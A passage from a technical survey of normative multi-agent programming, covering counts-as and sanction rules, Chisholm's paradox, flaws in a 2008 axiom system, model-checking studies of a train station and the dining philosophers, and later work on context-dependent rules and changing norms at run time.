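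Like the closure under counts-as rules alone, the repaired rule always finishes if a program has no variables but may run for ever if it has them. Aştefănoaei and colleagues give an abstract example with three rules, which could describe a fare-dodger's fines:

- Counts-as: {dodged(x)} ⇒ {viol(x)}
- Counts-as: {unpaid(x), viol(x)} ⇒ {viol(viol(x))}
- Sanction: {viol(x)} ⇒ {unpaid(x)}

If Ann dodges a fare, the organisation derives viol(Ann) and then unpaid(Ann). Together these produce viol(viol(Ann)), which brings a new fine, unpaid(viol(Ann)), and so on. Each fine counts as unpaid as soon as the organisation issues it. All this happens within one step, so Ann never gets a chance to pay and no other agent can act.

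Both counts-as rules here meet the earlier restriction (a brute fact in the condition and the same variables on both sides), but the sanction rule keeps adding new brute facts. Aştefănoaei and colleagues therefore add a condition on sanctions. If a sanction produces the same kind of brute fact that appears in a counts-as rule's condition, the expression inside its brackets must be shorter than the one in the counts-as rule. This prevents repeated sanctions from producing ever longer expressions. The fare-dodging rules don't meet this condition because both use unpaid(x), so the bracketed expressions are the same length.

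The bank example, which motivated the repair, would also fail this condition. In a direct translation, the fine produces overdrawn(x) and the bank's rule tests overdrawn(x), so the expressions have the same length, even though the process stops after two rounds. The other suggestion, a limit on how deeply facts may be nested, works better here because it rules out viol(viol(x)) but still allows the bank's rules.

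A limit on nesting is not enough if facts can contain growing numbers. In a later version of the language, Aştefănoaei, de Boer and Dastani (2010), in *Strategic Executions of Choreographed Timed Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, give each agent a clock. A fine that is still unpaid when the agent's clock shows more than 100 units counts as a violation, and the sanction is a fine of twice the amount. Under the repaired rule, a fine of 25 would become 50, then 100, then 200, without end, because the clock still shows more than 100 and each new fine is also unpaid. (An agent could avoid the first doubling by resetting its clock in time, since the agents control their own clocks.)

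Aştefănoaei, de Boer and Dastani ran their schedules only on a version without clocks, where this problem doesn't arise. They also changed how a designer selects a schedule. The 2009 paper built each schedule into the definition of the language, to avoid mistakes by whoever implemented it. The 2010 paper instead gives actions, counts-as rules and sanction rules separate transitions, and a short expression outside the language determines their order. Apart from the test for viol⊥ and the outer repetition, two of these expressions are:

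- "Vigilant": act ; counts-as! ; sanction!
- "Totalitarian": act ; (counts-as! ; sanction!)!

The exclamation mark means "repeat until no longer possible", so the vigilant schedule corresponds to (ACS)\* and the totalitarian one to (A(CS)\*)\*. In the train example the two give the same result, because the fine for having no ticket doesn't trigger any further rule. A third schedule, "liberal", places no restriction on when the rules run, so a passenger without a ticket may end up on the platform with or without a fine.

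### Checking later

If C and S run separately from actions, nothing forces them to run at all. In a system where some agent can always act, one possible run consists of actions only, and a violation then remains unpunished for ever although the rule against it is always ready to apply. To exclude such runs, Aştefănoaei and colleagues require fairness for every rule r:

F G enabled(r) → G F taken(r)

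Fairness here means that if the rule can always be applied from some point on, the organisation must apply it again and again. Under this assumption, we can ask whether a looser schedule enforces a norm in all fair runs. But fairness doesn't set a deadline, so a fine may arrive after any number of further actions.

Fairness also does not guarantee that the organisation detects violations that disappear before the check. Suppose someone takes an item from a shop without paying and later puts it back. Under ((AC)\*S)\*, the counts-as rules run after the taking, so the organisation records a theft. Under (A\*C\*S\*)\*, they may not run until the item is back on the shelf. The organisation then detects nothing, and the run is still fair because the rule against theft was not continually applicable. Whether this matters depends on the norm. A shop may not mind if the item is returned, but a hospital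 would want to know that someone had read a patient's file, even if they closed it before the check. A history like the one Tinnemeier and colleagues use would solve the problem, since a late check could still find the state in which the file was open.

The two looser schedules also treat past violations differently. Under ((AC)\*S)\*, the organisation adds new violations to the old ones and keeps them on record after punishing them. A passenger who paid a fine could therefore be fined again for the same violation the next time S ran. Under (A\*C\*S\*)\*, each round of sanctions clears the record of violations.

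### Chisholm's neighbours

Aştefănoaei and colleagues also tried their language on a puzzle that the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published in 1963. It concerns a contrary-to-duty obligation, a duty that applies only to someone who has broken another duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* sets out its four sentences, with O for "it ought to be that":

1. Jones ought to go and help the neighbours: O(go).
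2. It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming: O(go → tell).
3. If Jones doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming: ¬go → O(¬tell).
4. Jones doesn't go: ¬go.

Standard deontic logic makes these sentences inconsistent, although they seem perfectly consistent. Sentences 1 and 2 entail that Jones ought to tell the neighbours, while 3 and 4 entail that he ought not to, and the logic doesn't allow contradictory obligations. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains, rewriting one of the conditionals removes the contradiction but makes one sentence follow from another. For example, if sentence 3 becomes O(¬go → ¬tell), it follows from sentence 1.

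Aştefănoaei and colleagues applied (A(CS)\*)\* to an agent that tells the neighbours it is coming and does nothing else. They obtained two violations, one for not going and another for telling without going. A natural translation of the norms into counts-as rules shows why:

- {not gone} ⇒ {viol1}
- {gone, not told} ⇒ {viol2}
- {not gone, told} ⇒ {viol3}

An agent that goes and tells commits no violation. One that goes without telling commits viol2, one that does neither commits viol1, and one that tells but doesn't go commits both viol1 and viol3. The program derives violations rather than obligations, so no contradiction arises. With a single label "viol" instead of three, the third rule would be redundant, because not going would already count as a violation whether or not the agent tells anyone.

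Deontic logicians want more than this. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carmo and Jones require a solution to represent that a violation has occurred, which the program does, but also to derive what the agent ought to do, both ideally and in the actual situation. In the example, once it is settled that Jones isn't going, he ought to keep quiet, but the program can only record a second violation if he doesn't. It also records the two violations separately, without showing that the duty not to tell is a way of making the best of having broken the duty to go.

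Aştefănoaei and colleagues call their approach "classical", say the result is what one might expect, and leave more refined treatments for future work. One such treatment they mention, van der Torre and Tan's *The Temporal Analysis of Chisholm's Paradox* (1998), combines time with preferences between outcomes. The puzzle is still open, since Won argues in *Chisholm's Paradox Revisited* that even the now standard semantics for "ought" has trouble with such duties.

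Timing is the more practical difficulty for a normative organisation. People normally announce a visit before they set out. If the organisation checks for violations after every action, an agent that has told the neighbours but not yet left already incurs viol1 and viol3, and any fines attached to them, before it has done anything wrong. A designer can prevent this by adding "the visit is due" to the conditions of both.

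## Proving that violations are punished or prevented (2008–2009)

Running a program by hand covers only one sequence of actions at a time. A designer relying on the station program needs to know that, whatever the passengers do, a fine follows every ticketless entry and nobody boards without a ticket. In 2008 and 2009, Dastani and colleagues set up a logic in which a person can prove such properties, while Aştefănoaei and colleagues and, separately, Dennis and colleagues used model checking, in which a computer searches the states a program can reach. The main proof is valid, but the logic around it is inconsistent, and some of the computer checks tested less than their names suggest.

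### A logic of what actions lead to

Dastani and colleagues started from propositional dynamic logic, which has formulas about what holds after an action. The formula [enter]φ means that φ holds after every possible way of entering, and ⟨enter⟩φ means that φ holds after at least one. If entering is impossible, [enter]φ is true for any φ, because there are no outcomes to check. So [enter]⊥, where ⊥ is a contradiction, means that entering is impossible. The formula ⟨enter⟩⊤, where ⊤ is always true, means that entering is possible.

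To the usual axioms of dynamic logic they added seven for normative programs:

| Axiom | What it means |
|---|---|
| Consistency | A fact and its opposite never hold together |
| Counts-as | Wherever the condition of a counts-as rule holds, so does its conclusion |
| Sanction | Wherever a violation holds, so does its sanction |
| Regimentation | viol⊥ implies a contradiction, so no state contains it |
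| Frame | An action whose precondition holds has its listed results and leaves all other brute facts as they were |
| Non-executability | An action can't occur if none of its preconditions holds |
| Executability | An action can occur whenever one of its preconditions holds |

The counts-as axiom uses the ordinary "if" of logic, so the inference about Nixon and the wedding is valid again when someone reasons about a program, although the program itself can't make that inference.

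With several agents, the order of their actions matters. The logic represents a system as all the ways of interleaving its agents' actions, so two agents with two actions each give six possible orders. A safety property must hold at the end of all six, and a liveness property at the end of at least one.

### The proof about the ticketless passenger

The property to prove is that a passenger who starts outside the station without a ticket cannot enter and then embark. In symbols, the starting facts imply [enter; embark]⊥. Dastani and colleagues prove it in six steps:

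1. By the frame axiom, entering puts the passenger on the platform, still outside the train and still without a ticket.
2. By the same axiom, embarking from there puts the passenger in the train, still without a ticket.
3. By the counts-as axiom, being in the train without a ticket implies viol⊥.
4. By the regimentation axiom, being in the train without a ticket therefore implies a contradiction.
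5. Steps 2 and 4 make embarking impossible for a ticketless passenger on the platform. With step 1, the starting facts imply [enter][embark]⊥.
6. This is equivalent to [enter; embark]⊥.

The proof uses only the descriptions of the two actions and one counts-as rule, so it does not depend on how the passenger's program works internally.

Two further properties serve as examples, without proofs. The first, that entering without a ticket leads to a violation and a fine, follows from the frame, counts-as and sanction axioms. The second is that a passenger who buys a ticket if necessary and then enters can end up on the platform with "not fined" on record. The station program doesn't satisfy the second property because it never records "not fined". Adding that fact at the start would make the property true, but ticketless entry would then be blocked instead of fined, as happened in the hand-run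 version.

### Two contradictions in the axioms

The six-step proof doesn't use the executability axiom. If we add that axiom to the same steps, we can derive much more than Dastani and colleagues intended:

1. Take a passenger on the platform, outside the train and without a ticket. By steps 2 and 4 of the proof, this passenger can't embark.
2. The precondition of "embark" is only that the passenger is on the platform and not in the train. It holds here, so by executability this passenger can embark.
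3. These two conclusions contradict each other, so no state can contain such a passenger.
4. Entering without a ticket leads to exactly that state, so it is impossible to enter from the starting state.
5. But the precondition of "enter" holds in the starting state, so by executability it is possible to enter.

The station's starting state is therefore inconsistent. The paper doesn't mention this, but it follows from the axioms as stated. Since a contradiction implies everything, one can prove both that a passenger who enters without a ticket gets a fine and that the same passenger doesn't. Whenever the record specifies whether a passenger is on the platform and whether they are in the train, one can prove that it can't also contain "not ticket".

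The axiom doesn't match the program, because executability depends only on an action's precondition, while the program also checks the action's result for viol⊥. A better axiom would allow an action if its precondition holds and its result, including the verdicts and sanctions, contains neither viol⊥ nor a contradiction. The proof about the ticketless passenger would still hold with this change.

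Fines cause another conflict, even in a program without viol⊥. The frame axiom preserves any statement about brute facts that the action's listed results don't mention. "Enter" lists only "at platform", so if there is no fine on record before a passenger enters, there should be none afterwards. But by the counts-as and sanction axioms, a ticketless passenger on the platform has a fine. So nobody can enter without a ticket unless they already have a fine. To avoid this, the frame axiom has to exempt any fact that a sanction might change.

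These conflicts also affect the paper's main theorem, that the axioms are sound and weakly complete, meaning that a formula is provable exactly if it is true in every model. A model is a set of states, all of which obey the rules, linked by actions. Suppose one state has a ticketless passenger on the platform. If actions change only what they list, embarking has no permitted outcome, so the executability axiom is false in that state. As printed, the definition of a model requires only that the listed results hold afterwards, so the passenger might acquire a ticket just by embarking. That could make executability true, but it makes the frame axiom false. Either way, an axiom is false in some models, so the logic isn't sound.

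All this concerns the 2008 axioms. Dastani, Meyer and Grossi returned to the subject in *A logic for normative multi-agent programs* (2013). The problem seems easy to fix, but it matters in practice because Dastani and colleagues were planning a semi-automatic proof checker based on the logic. With these axioms, the checker could have certified any property of a ticketless passenger, true or false.

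### Running the definition in Maude

Aştefănoaei and colleagues executed the definition of the language directly instead of using axioms. They used Maude, a programming language in which a state is an expression and each step applies a rule to rewrite it. The rule for what happens when an agent acts becomes a rewrite rule with almost the same form, so they did not need to write a separate interpreter, which might have differed from the definition. Maude also has a model checker for linear temporal logic, which either confirms that a property holds in every run or returns a run in which it fails.

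They tested a passenger with a fixed plan to enter and then embark, and checked two properties:

- Enforcement: if the passenger is at the platform without a ticket, the passenger will eventually have a fee to pay.
- Regimentation: it is always the case that if the passenger is in the train, the passenger has a ticket.

They first ran the checks with the rule that derives viol⊥ disabled. Enforcement held, but regimentation failed, with a counterexample in which the passenger enters and boards without a ticket. When they enabled the rule, regimentation held too. The passenger then reaches the platform but can't embark and has no other plan, so the system comes to a standstill.

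The comparison isolates the rule's effect because the passenger and the property stay the same. The passenger must also try to break the norm. Aştefănoaei and colleagues note that if the plan included buying a ticket, regimentation would hold trivially, with or without the rule.

The enforcement check would have succeeded even if the program had contained no sanction rule. The printed enforcement formula lacks the "always" that begins the regimentation formula, so the model checker evaluates it only at the start of the run. At that point the passenger isn't on the platform, so the formula's "if" condition is false, which makes the whole formula true.

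Enforcement holds in this program because the organisation adds the fee in the same step in which the passenger enters. The formula would still be true if it began with "always", and that version would be false without the sanction rule. But the result in the paper is not evidence that enforcement holds.

These checks also cover only one program with one agent. They don't prove that the language always enforces norms, and under the basic schedule it doesn't, as the example of the driver whose fine overdraws a bank account shows.

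### Three agents and three chopsticks

Dennis and colleagues checked a system in which several agents competed for resources. They used the extended language of Tinnemeier and colleagues, which they named ORWELL, and built it into MCAPL, a framework for model checking programs written in different agent languages. MCAPL runs on Java PathFinder, a Java virtual machine that can return to earlier points in a run and try every order in which the agents might act.

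To fit ORWELL into this framework, the study splits the organisation's single step into stages and adds a final one that returns a result to the agent. It does not verify that this version matches the original definition. None of its 23 transition rules blocks an action because of viol⊥, so the study is about enforcement, not regimentation.

The test case was the dining philosophers, a standard problem about shared resources. Five agents sit round a table with one chopstick between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent sticks to eat. If all of them pick up the stick on the same side and wait for the other, nobody can ever eat, which is a deadlock. One solution is for odd-numbered agents to pick up their right stick first and even-numbered agents their left. The organisation turns this protocol into norms:

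| Rule | Condition | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Counts-as, odd agents | holds left stick, not right, has food | violation |
| Counts-as, even agents | holds right stick, not left, has food | violation |
| Counts-as, all agents | no food, holds neither stick | reward due |
| Sanction (punishment) | violation | no food, punished |
| Sanction (reward) | reward due | food, rewarded |

An agent that eats and then puts both sticks down gets a new helping. An agent that starts with the wrong stick loses its food, so it can't eat even if it gets the other stick.

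To save time, Dennis and colleagues cut the table to three agents. They then tried three groups:

- System A has agents that follow the protocol. They are written in GOAL, a language in which an agent has explicit goals and beliefs.
- System B has three identical GOAL agents that all pick up their right stick first, so agent 2 breaks the protocol.
- System C has agents that choose almost at random among picking up either stick, putting down either stick and eating. Each takes at most five actions.

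The model checker had access to the beliefs of the GOAL agents, which makes them "white box" agents. It treated the random agents as black boxes.

Three properties were checked in each system. Property 1 is that whenever all agents hold their right stick, or all hold their left, at least one of them believes it has eaten and so is about to put its sticks down. Property 2 is that an agent that has been punished never has food again. Property 3 is that an agent that violates the protocol either has no food from then on or eventually gets a reward.

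| | System A (protocol) | System B (all right first) | System C (random) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property 1 | True: 40 min, 8,214 states | False: 2 min, 432 states | False: 16 s, 46 states |
| Property 2 | True: 40 min, 8,214 states | True: 30 min, 5,622 states | False: 11 s, 57 states |
| Property 3 | True: 1 h 7 min, 9,878 states | True: 1 h 2 min, 10,352 states | True: 15 h, 256,049 states |

The false results were quick because one counterexample is enough, whereas a true result requires a search of every reachable state.

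### Why a punished agent gets fed again

Property 2 fails for the random agents because of how the reward rule interacts with the punishment. Suppose agent 1, which should start with its right stick, picks up the left one:

1. It holds only its left stick and has food, which counts as a violation. The organisation takes its food and records "punished".
2. It puts the stick down. It now has no food and holds neither stick, so it is due a reward.
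3. The organisation gives it food and records "rewarded". Nothing deletes "punished", so the agent has both facts on record.

The reward rule works the same way whether the plate is empty because the agent has eaten or because of a punishment, so an agent can cancel the penalty just by putting the stick back.

A designer might accept this as a second chance for an agent that has returned the stick. If not, the simplest repair is to add "not punished" to the condition for a reward, but then one mistake would permanently deprive an agent of food. A more lenient option is to record when an agent has eaten and reward only agents that have eaten.

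The GOAL agents satisfy Property 2 for different reasons in the two systems. The agents in System A never break the protocol. In System B, agent 2 breaks it, but the published code makes an agent put its sticks down only after eating. Agent 2 has lost its food, so it never qualifies for the reward.

This is hardly a success for the norm, because if agent 2 gets both its sticks, it keeps trying to eat from an empty plate and never puts them down. Only one stick is then left for the other agents, so none of them can eat. The table of results doesn't show this because none of the three properties is about whether every agent eventually eats.

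The punishment doesn't prevent the deadlock in System B either. Once all three agents have picked up their right sticks, agent 2 has no food, but it still has the stick that agent 1 is waiting for. A sanction that returned the stick to the table would address the cause directly. The program's sanction works only if agents foresee the loss of food and change their behaviour, which these agents were not written to do.

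One can infer Property 3 from two sanction rules without a model checker. The organisation takes a violator's food in the same cycle as the violation, and only the reward rule can give it back. That rule also records "rewarded", so an agent that gets food back has always had a reward. The fifteen-hour search of System C confirmed this inference, although it could also have uncovered an error in the implementation.

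The printed formula for Property 3 doesn't quite match this description, because it covers any agent that holds its left stick without its right, which is correct behaviour for agent 2. A random agent 2 could pick up its left stick and then do nothing useful. It would keep its food and get no reward, making the formula false. The "true" in the table fits the property as Dennis and colleagues describe it in words.

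### A bug that only obedient agents could reveal

In an early version of the program, the organisation returned no result when an agent tried to pick up a stick that another agent was holding. The agent's code expected either "up" or "down", so without a result the agent could in some runs assume that it had the stick and go on to the next part of its plan.

At a table for three, agent 3's right stick is also agent 2's left stick, and both agents should pick it up first. If agent 2 gets there before agent 3, agent 3 receives no answer, believes it has its right stick and picks up its left. It now holds only its left stick, which is a violation for an odd-numbered agent, so it loses its food. The agent's plan was correct, but the organisation hadn't given it the information it needed to follow the norm.

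Dennis and colleagues point out that this mistake would have been hard to find with agents whose internal state was unknown. Random agents break the protocol anyway, so one more violation wouldn't have looked suspicious. With agents that were supposed to obey, any violation indicated a mistake. The fix was an extra effect rule that returns "down" when the stick isn't available.

This is a good argument for testing an organisation with sample agents, even if it will later supervise agents that nobody can inspect. Outside programmers can also use a verified sample as a guide, as Dennis and colleagues suggest. But a result about the sample agents may not hold for other agents. Properties 1 and 2 hold in System A and fail in System C, although both systems have the same organisation.

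Checking took a long time for such a small table. The checker handled only a few states a second, partly because Java PathFinder has to store the information it needs to backtrack. Dennis and colleagues had already reduced the search by checking the properties only after each full cycle of the organisation and by limiting the random agents, which, for instance, couldn't put down a stick before they had tried to pick one up. The search for System C was still about 25 times as large as the largest one for the other systems, mainly because random agents keep attempting impossible actions.

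### Later work on verification

*Norm Specification and Verification in Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2018) surveys the methods developed over the following decade. It divides the problem into several questions, beginning with whether a set of norms is consistent and whether a given system ever violates it.

The second question is ordinary model checking if violations can be expressed in temporal logic. The Maude checks use linear temporal logic, for which the checking time can grow exponentially with the length of the formula but only linearly with the number of states. However, the number of states can itself grow very quickly as agents are added.

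Guido Governatori, a researcher on legal reasoning, questioned in 2015 whether temporal logic can express real norms. In his example, collecting personal data without a court's authorisation is forbidden, but destroying the data makes up for it. Collecting medical data is forbidden unless collecting personal data is permitted. He translated these norms into temporal logic and applied them to a case in which somebody collected both kinds of data without authorisation and then destroyed the personal data. All the formulas held, even though collecting the medical data was illegal.

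Alechina, Dastani and Logan reply that the translation is at fault, because it treats "permitted" as "will eventually happen". They describe the violations instead:

F(¬C ∧ (D ∨ (A ∧ ¬F B)))

Here C is the court's authorisation, D the collection of medical data, A the collection of personal data and B its destruction. The formula is true if at some point, without authorisation, someone collects medical data or collects personal data that nobody ever destroys. It classifies Governatori's case correctly. The reply is convincing for detecting violations, and it follows the same approach as counts-as rules.

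In 2013, Alechina, Dastani and Logan published a method for checking whether adding norms to a system gives it a property that it previously lacked. The method starts with a tree of everything that could happen without norms, adds a sanction to every state that violates an enforced norm, and removes every branch that contains a violation of a regimented one. One can then use the resulting tree to check, for example, whether the agents can reach a bad state without incurring at least a certain set of sanctions.

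This avoids the contradiction in the 2008 axioms because forbidden actions are removed from the tree. The method assumes that at least one branch remains, and it doesn't work exactly like the station program. If a passenger's only possible course is to enter and embark without a ticket, removing that branch also removes the entry, whereas the program would let the passenger in, fine them and then block the train door.

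All these methods examine a system before it runs. A monitor that watches a running system has only a finite history to judge, so it needs three verdicts. A norm is violated if no continuation could satisfy it, satisfied if every continuation would, and otherwise undecided. For example, a monitor can detect a violation of "never be in the train without a ticket" when it happens, but it can't detect a violation of "eventually buy a ticket", since the passenger might still buy one tomorrow. A designer who wants to punish that failure has to set a deadline. In the general construction, the monitor's size is also doubly exponential in the length of the norm.

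Preventing violations in a running system is harder than detecting them. Alechina, Bulling and colleagues point out in *Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead* that a norm may be enforceable in theory but not in practice. The test for viol⊥ checks only one step ahead. It can block an action that would lead directly to a forbidden state, but it can't detect that a harmless-looking action will leave an agent with only forbidden actions.

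## Counts-as rules that vary with context, change and spread over several organisations (from 2010)

In the Utrecht programs, a designer writes one list of rules in advance, and a single organisation applies it everywhere. This works for one station with a settled fare policy, but less well in an emergency, when ordinary conduct takes on a different meaning, or when the rules change while the system runs. Later work dropped these assumptions one at a time, first by adding the context that the 2008 language had left out of Searle's formula.

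### One event at two alarm levels

Huib Aldewereld, Frank Dignum and two colleagues used counts-as rules with explicit contexts in *Making Norms Concrete*, a paper for the multi-agent systems conference AAMAS 2010. Their example was crisis management, where the institutional meaning of an event depends on the alarm level.

At the station, a fire alarm would change the meaning of a ticketless entry:

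| | Normal operation | Fire alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A passenger without a ticket enters the platform | A passenger without a ticket enters the platform |
| Counts as | viol1 | evacuation |
| Response | Fine of 10 credits | None |

For a single rule, a context of this kind (unlike one of Grossi's) has the same effect as adding a condition such as "not alarm". It saves work only when many rules depend on the same circumstance.

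The designer has to plan for the end of a context as carefully as for its beginning. When the alarm stops, the passenger is still on the platform without a ticket. If the rules test only the present state, as in the 2008 language, the next action by anyone in the station will produce viol1 and a fine, although the passenger entered lawfully. To avoid this, the designer needs a rule about the act of entering, and the organisation must evaluate that act in the context in which it took place.

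### Statuses for agents, events and states

A Brazilian and French team, two of whose members had worked on S-Moise+, developed a language that separates acts from circumstances. Its rules, which de Brito, Hübner and Boissier (2019) describe in *Coupling the normative regulation with the constitutive state management*, have the form "x counts as y when t while m". The x is an agent, an event or a state of the environment, and y is its institutional status. The event t starts the status, and the condition m must keep holding for the status to last.

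For example, Bob might become a bidder when he registers and remain one while the auction is open. If bidders count as auction participants, Bob loses both statuses when the auction closes. The 2008 language recalculated institutional facts from the current brute facts, so Bob would have remained a bidder only if his registration had left a brute fact behind. The x can also be empty, in which case the status has no physical bearer. This allows for money that exists only as a bank balance, the case that Barry Smith had raised against Searle.

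Norms are separate from these rules and refer only to statuses. A norm applies to agents with a certain status, such as "firefighter", and each of them gets its own copy of the obligation. The norm has four conditions: one that activates it, one that must hold in the meantime, one that fulfils it and one that repairs a violation. It also sets a time limit for the repair.

In the team's example, people signal their decisions during a crisis by placing tagged objects on an electronic table. Under one of the rules, putting an object at coordinates (2,2) counts as evacuating the downtown area. The mayor must evacuate zones that count as secure, and firefighters must evacuate insecure ones.

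| Step | What happens | What it counts as | Effect on obligations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The crisis is in its preventive phase. Bob checks in at the mayor's table, and Tom, Jim and Ana at the fire brigade's | Downtown is secure, Bob is mayor, the others are firefighters | Bob must evacuate downtown |
| 2 | Bob puts the object at (2,2) | Evacuation by Bob | Bob has fulfilled his obligation |
| 3 | The emergency phase begins, with 50 people downtown | Downtown is insecure | Tom, Jim and Ana must each evacuate it |
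| 4 | Tom puts the object at (2,2), and Jim sends a message | Evacuation by Tom and by Jim | Tom and Jim have fulfilled theirs |
| 5 | The preventive phase returns | Downtown is secure | Ana is in violation |

Bob in step 2 and Tom in step 4 perform the same action, but Bob's fulfils a mayor's duty in one phase and Tom's fulfils a firefighter's duty in the other. If Bob had acted in step 4 instead, he would not have fulfilled anyone's duty.

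Ana is in violation even though two colleagues had already ordered the evacuation, because "evacuate" is the status of an event, and an obligation to produce an event falls on each agent separately. If the designer had instead required a state, "downtown is evacuated", de Brito and colleagues' definitions would have released all three firefighters, including Ana, as soon as any of them achieved it.

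Under the printed transition rules, step 5 also gives Bob a second obligation to evacuate, which the published results leave out. Downtown is secure again and Bob is still the mayor, so the activation condition of his original norm holds, and the rules don't distinguish a new danger from one he has already dealt with. The station program had a similar problem distinguishing a new offence from an old one.

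An agent that loses a status is released from the obligations attached to it. This seems right for a firefighter who goes off duty, but the release also covers violations that can still be repaired, so an agent could escape a penalty by giving up its role in time. De Brito and colleagues acknowledge that obligations could instead outlast the status, and they think the choice depends on the society.

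De Brito and colleagues disagree with the Utrecht group, and with the 2010 crisis paper, mainly about what counts-as rules are for. In those systems, the rules make certain circumstances count as violations. In de Brito and colleagues' system, they only define the vocabulary in which norms are written, and a violation occurs when an agent fails to meet a norm. Their organisation can therefore give an agent a list of its current duties, which the 2008 language could not. It can also reject a badly formed norm, such as one in which "evacuate" is the bearer of a duty and "firefighter" is its goal. However, this approach needs a second mechanism alongside the counts-as rules, with its own rules about when obligations begin and end. The older method is simpler and loses very little when a station has only a handful of prohibitions.

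### Changing norms while the system runs

If a railway raises its fines or lifts a ban, the designer may have to change the norms while the program is running, because an open system with agents constantly arriving may never have a convenient moment to stop and restart. Tinnemeier, Dastani and Meyer's *Programming Norm Change* (2010) adds rules for altering norms at run time. The programmer can write rules that change either a norm scheme, which is the general rule, or a norm instance, which is the obligation or prohibition that the scheme has created for a particular agent.

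The difference matters for anyone who already has an obligation. *Norms for Distributed Organizations* (Testerink, 2012) presents a later Utrecht language that uses the same distinction, and its speed-limit example shows why the distinction matters. Electronic signs display a speed limit, and a car that passes a sign acquires an obligation to keep to it. Suppose Ann passes a sign showing 100 km/h, and the organisation then lowers the limit to 70 because of an accident ahead.

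- If only the scheme changes, Ann's obligation stays at 100, and the next car to pass a sign gets one of 70.
- If Ann's instance changes too, Ann may break a limit that no sign has yet shown her.

The first option is fairer and the second is safer, provided the organisation can inform Ann. Neither is right for every norm, so it makes sense to let the programmer decide.

In the 2008 language, deleting a counts-as rule would remove the violations it had already produced but leave the fines. Repealing the ticket rule would thus erase all violations for travelling without a ticket, but no fines would be refunded. A designer who wants a full amnesty has to cancel the fines separately, and one who wants to preserve the record has to store past violations as brute facts.

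A change may also have consequences that its author did not foresee. *A Dynamic Logic of Norm Change* (Knobbout, Dastani and Meyer) treats adding a norm as a step that a formula can describe, much as [enter]φ describes what holds after entering. One can then try to prove, before adding a norm, that the system will have a certain property afterwards.

### When a vote counts as a change of rule

Rules also determine who may change a rule, so King and colleagues treat a rule change as something that an act can count as. Under a rule such as "a majority vote in parliament counts as activating rule r from time t", the vote is the brute fact and the change is the institutional one. The time t may be in the past, as when the British government changed the law retroactively in 2008 so that UK residents in foreign business partnerships owed tax for earlier years.

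To represent this, King and colleagues model an institution's history as a series of versions. Within each version, events move the institution from one state to the next. Each successful rule change starts a new version, which begins from the same initial state and replays the same events under the amended rules. Version 2 can therefore include an obligation in force last Tuesday that was absent from version 1.

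It is hard to tell whether a change is legal because the change depends on a context that it may alter. The simplest case involves only the future. For example, Ada and Bertrand form a government, and their joint vote changes a rule as long as neither is a criminal.

1. They vote for a rule under which anyone found guilty of a crime becomes a criminal.
2. A court finds Bertrand guilty, so he becomes a criminal.
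3. They vote to repeal the rule, but the vote no longer counts, because one of the voters is a criminal.

By passing an ordinary-looking law, they have made themselves unable to undo it.

A retroactive change can remove the context that the vote for it depends on. Suppose a parliament votes at time 1 to abolish its power to repeal rules, with effect from time 0. If the vote succeeds, parliament had no such power at time 1, so the vote can't have succeeded. If it fails, parliament still had the power, so the vote should have succeeded.

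King and colleagues avoid the contradiction by looking for a history that agrees with itself. Roughly, the method is:

1. Assume that certain changes of rule take place.
2. Replay the events with those changes in force, including their effects on the past.
3. Keep the result only if the rules in the new history still license every change that it contains.
4. Where several histories pass, compare them at the earliest point at which they differ, and prefer one that includes additional changes there.

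At least one history always passes, because in the worst case the institution can drop every change. The abolition fails the test in step 3, so the parliament keeps its power. A vote to give up the power from now on would succeed, since the power would still exist at the moment of voting.

The same method lets one change undo another. In another example, parliament introduces a duty to paint new fences white, and someone builds a fence. The monarch then cancels the rule retroactively, so the owner no longer has to paint. Finally, parliament retroactively removes the monarch's power to cancel rules. The cancellation was therefore never valid, and the duty to paint the fence returns. This follows from the rules, although the owner could never have known whether the duty would last.

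A legal system can guard against such effects by attaching a condition to the power to legislate. King and colleagues model the European Convention on Human Rights, which forbids making people criminals retroactively, in this way. In their simplified version, a change is legal only if nobody acquires a past obligation to pay tax that they didn't have under the previous version:

PaS(P → (PrV(¬obl) → ¬obl))

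PaS means "in all past states", P means that the present version of the rules is being applied to a time before it came into force, and PrV means "in the same state of the previous version".

They then test the condition on a sequence based on British tax law. The last step would replace a rule that taxes foreign partnerships only in future with an older one that taxes them for past years as well. The condition correctly blocks the older rule. But deleting the current rule doesn't make anyone liable for anything, so the deletion is legal and goes ahead, leaving no tax rule.

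This result follows from the definitions, though it is a poor one for the treasury. The legislature voted for a replacement, but the condition applies to each half separately. A designer would probably want either both halves to take effect or neither.

The 2016 paper defines the method mathematically but doesn't implement it. The method also can't express an outright ban on retroactive laws, such as the one in the US Constitution. The designer can only leave out rules that permit such laws, and a later vote could add one.

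### Laws about laws

In the tax example, a change that breaches the Convention doesn't happen, which is regimentation applied to legislators. Real parliaments can often pass a law that breaks a treaty and face the consequences afterwards. King's thesis covers this possibility as multi-level governance, in which institutions at the lowest level regulate conduct and those above them regulate the regulations.

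One of its case studies has three levels: the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights, the Data Retention Directive, and the Data Retention Regulations. At the bottom, a phone company that fails to store data about its customers' calls commits a violation. The level above regulates the imposition of that duty. The higher rules are more abstract and concern matters such as privacy and fairness, so counts-as rules have to connect them to the lower rules. If imposing the duty counts as interfering with privacy, the lower institution may be in violation even when every phone company obeys it. The program checks whether the lower rules could ever have this effect.

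If there are, a second program searches for the smallest set of additions, deletions and amendments to the counts-as rules that would make the lower institution compliant. Keeping the changes small is meant to preserve what the institution's designers intended. This is a sensible starting point, but the size of an edit is only a rough guide to its importance, since deleting a single exception may change a law more than rewriting five definitions. A legislator would still need to check what each proposed repair does.

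King's higher institutions judge the content of rules, not whether anyone enforces them, so these levels don't bring back the regress of guards and supervisors. The regress remains for whoever is supposed to act on the judgement, because they would still need a supervisor.

### Organisations that each see part of the road

A single program could apply every level of rules, but using one for a road network would be a mistake. Testerink gives three reasons: thousands of cars would overload one organisation, different municipalities maintain different roads, and sending every observation to one place takes time. *Decentralized Runtime Norm Enforcement* (Testerink, 2017) adds that a central program is a single point of failure and that the law may forbid collecting sensitive data in one place.

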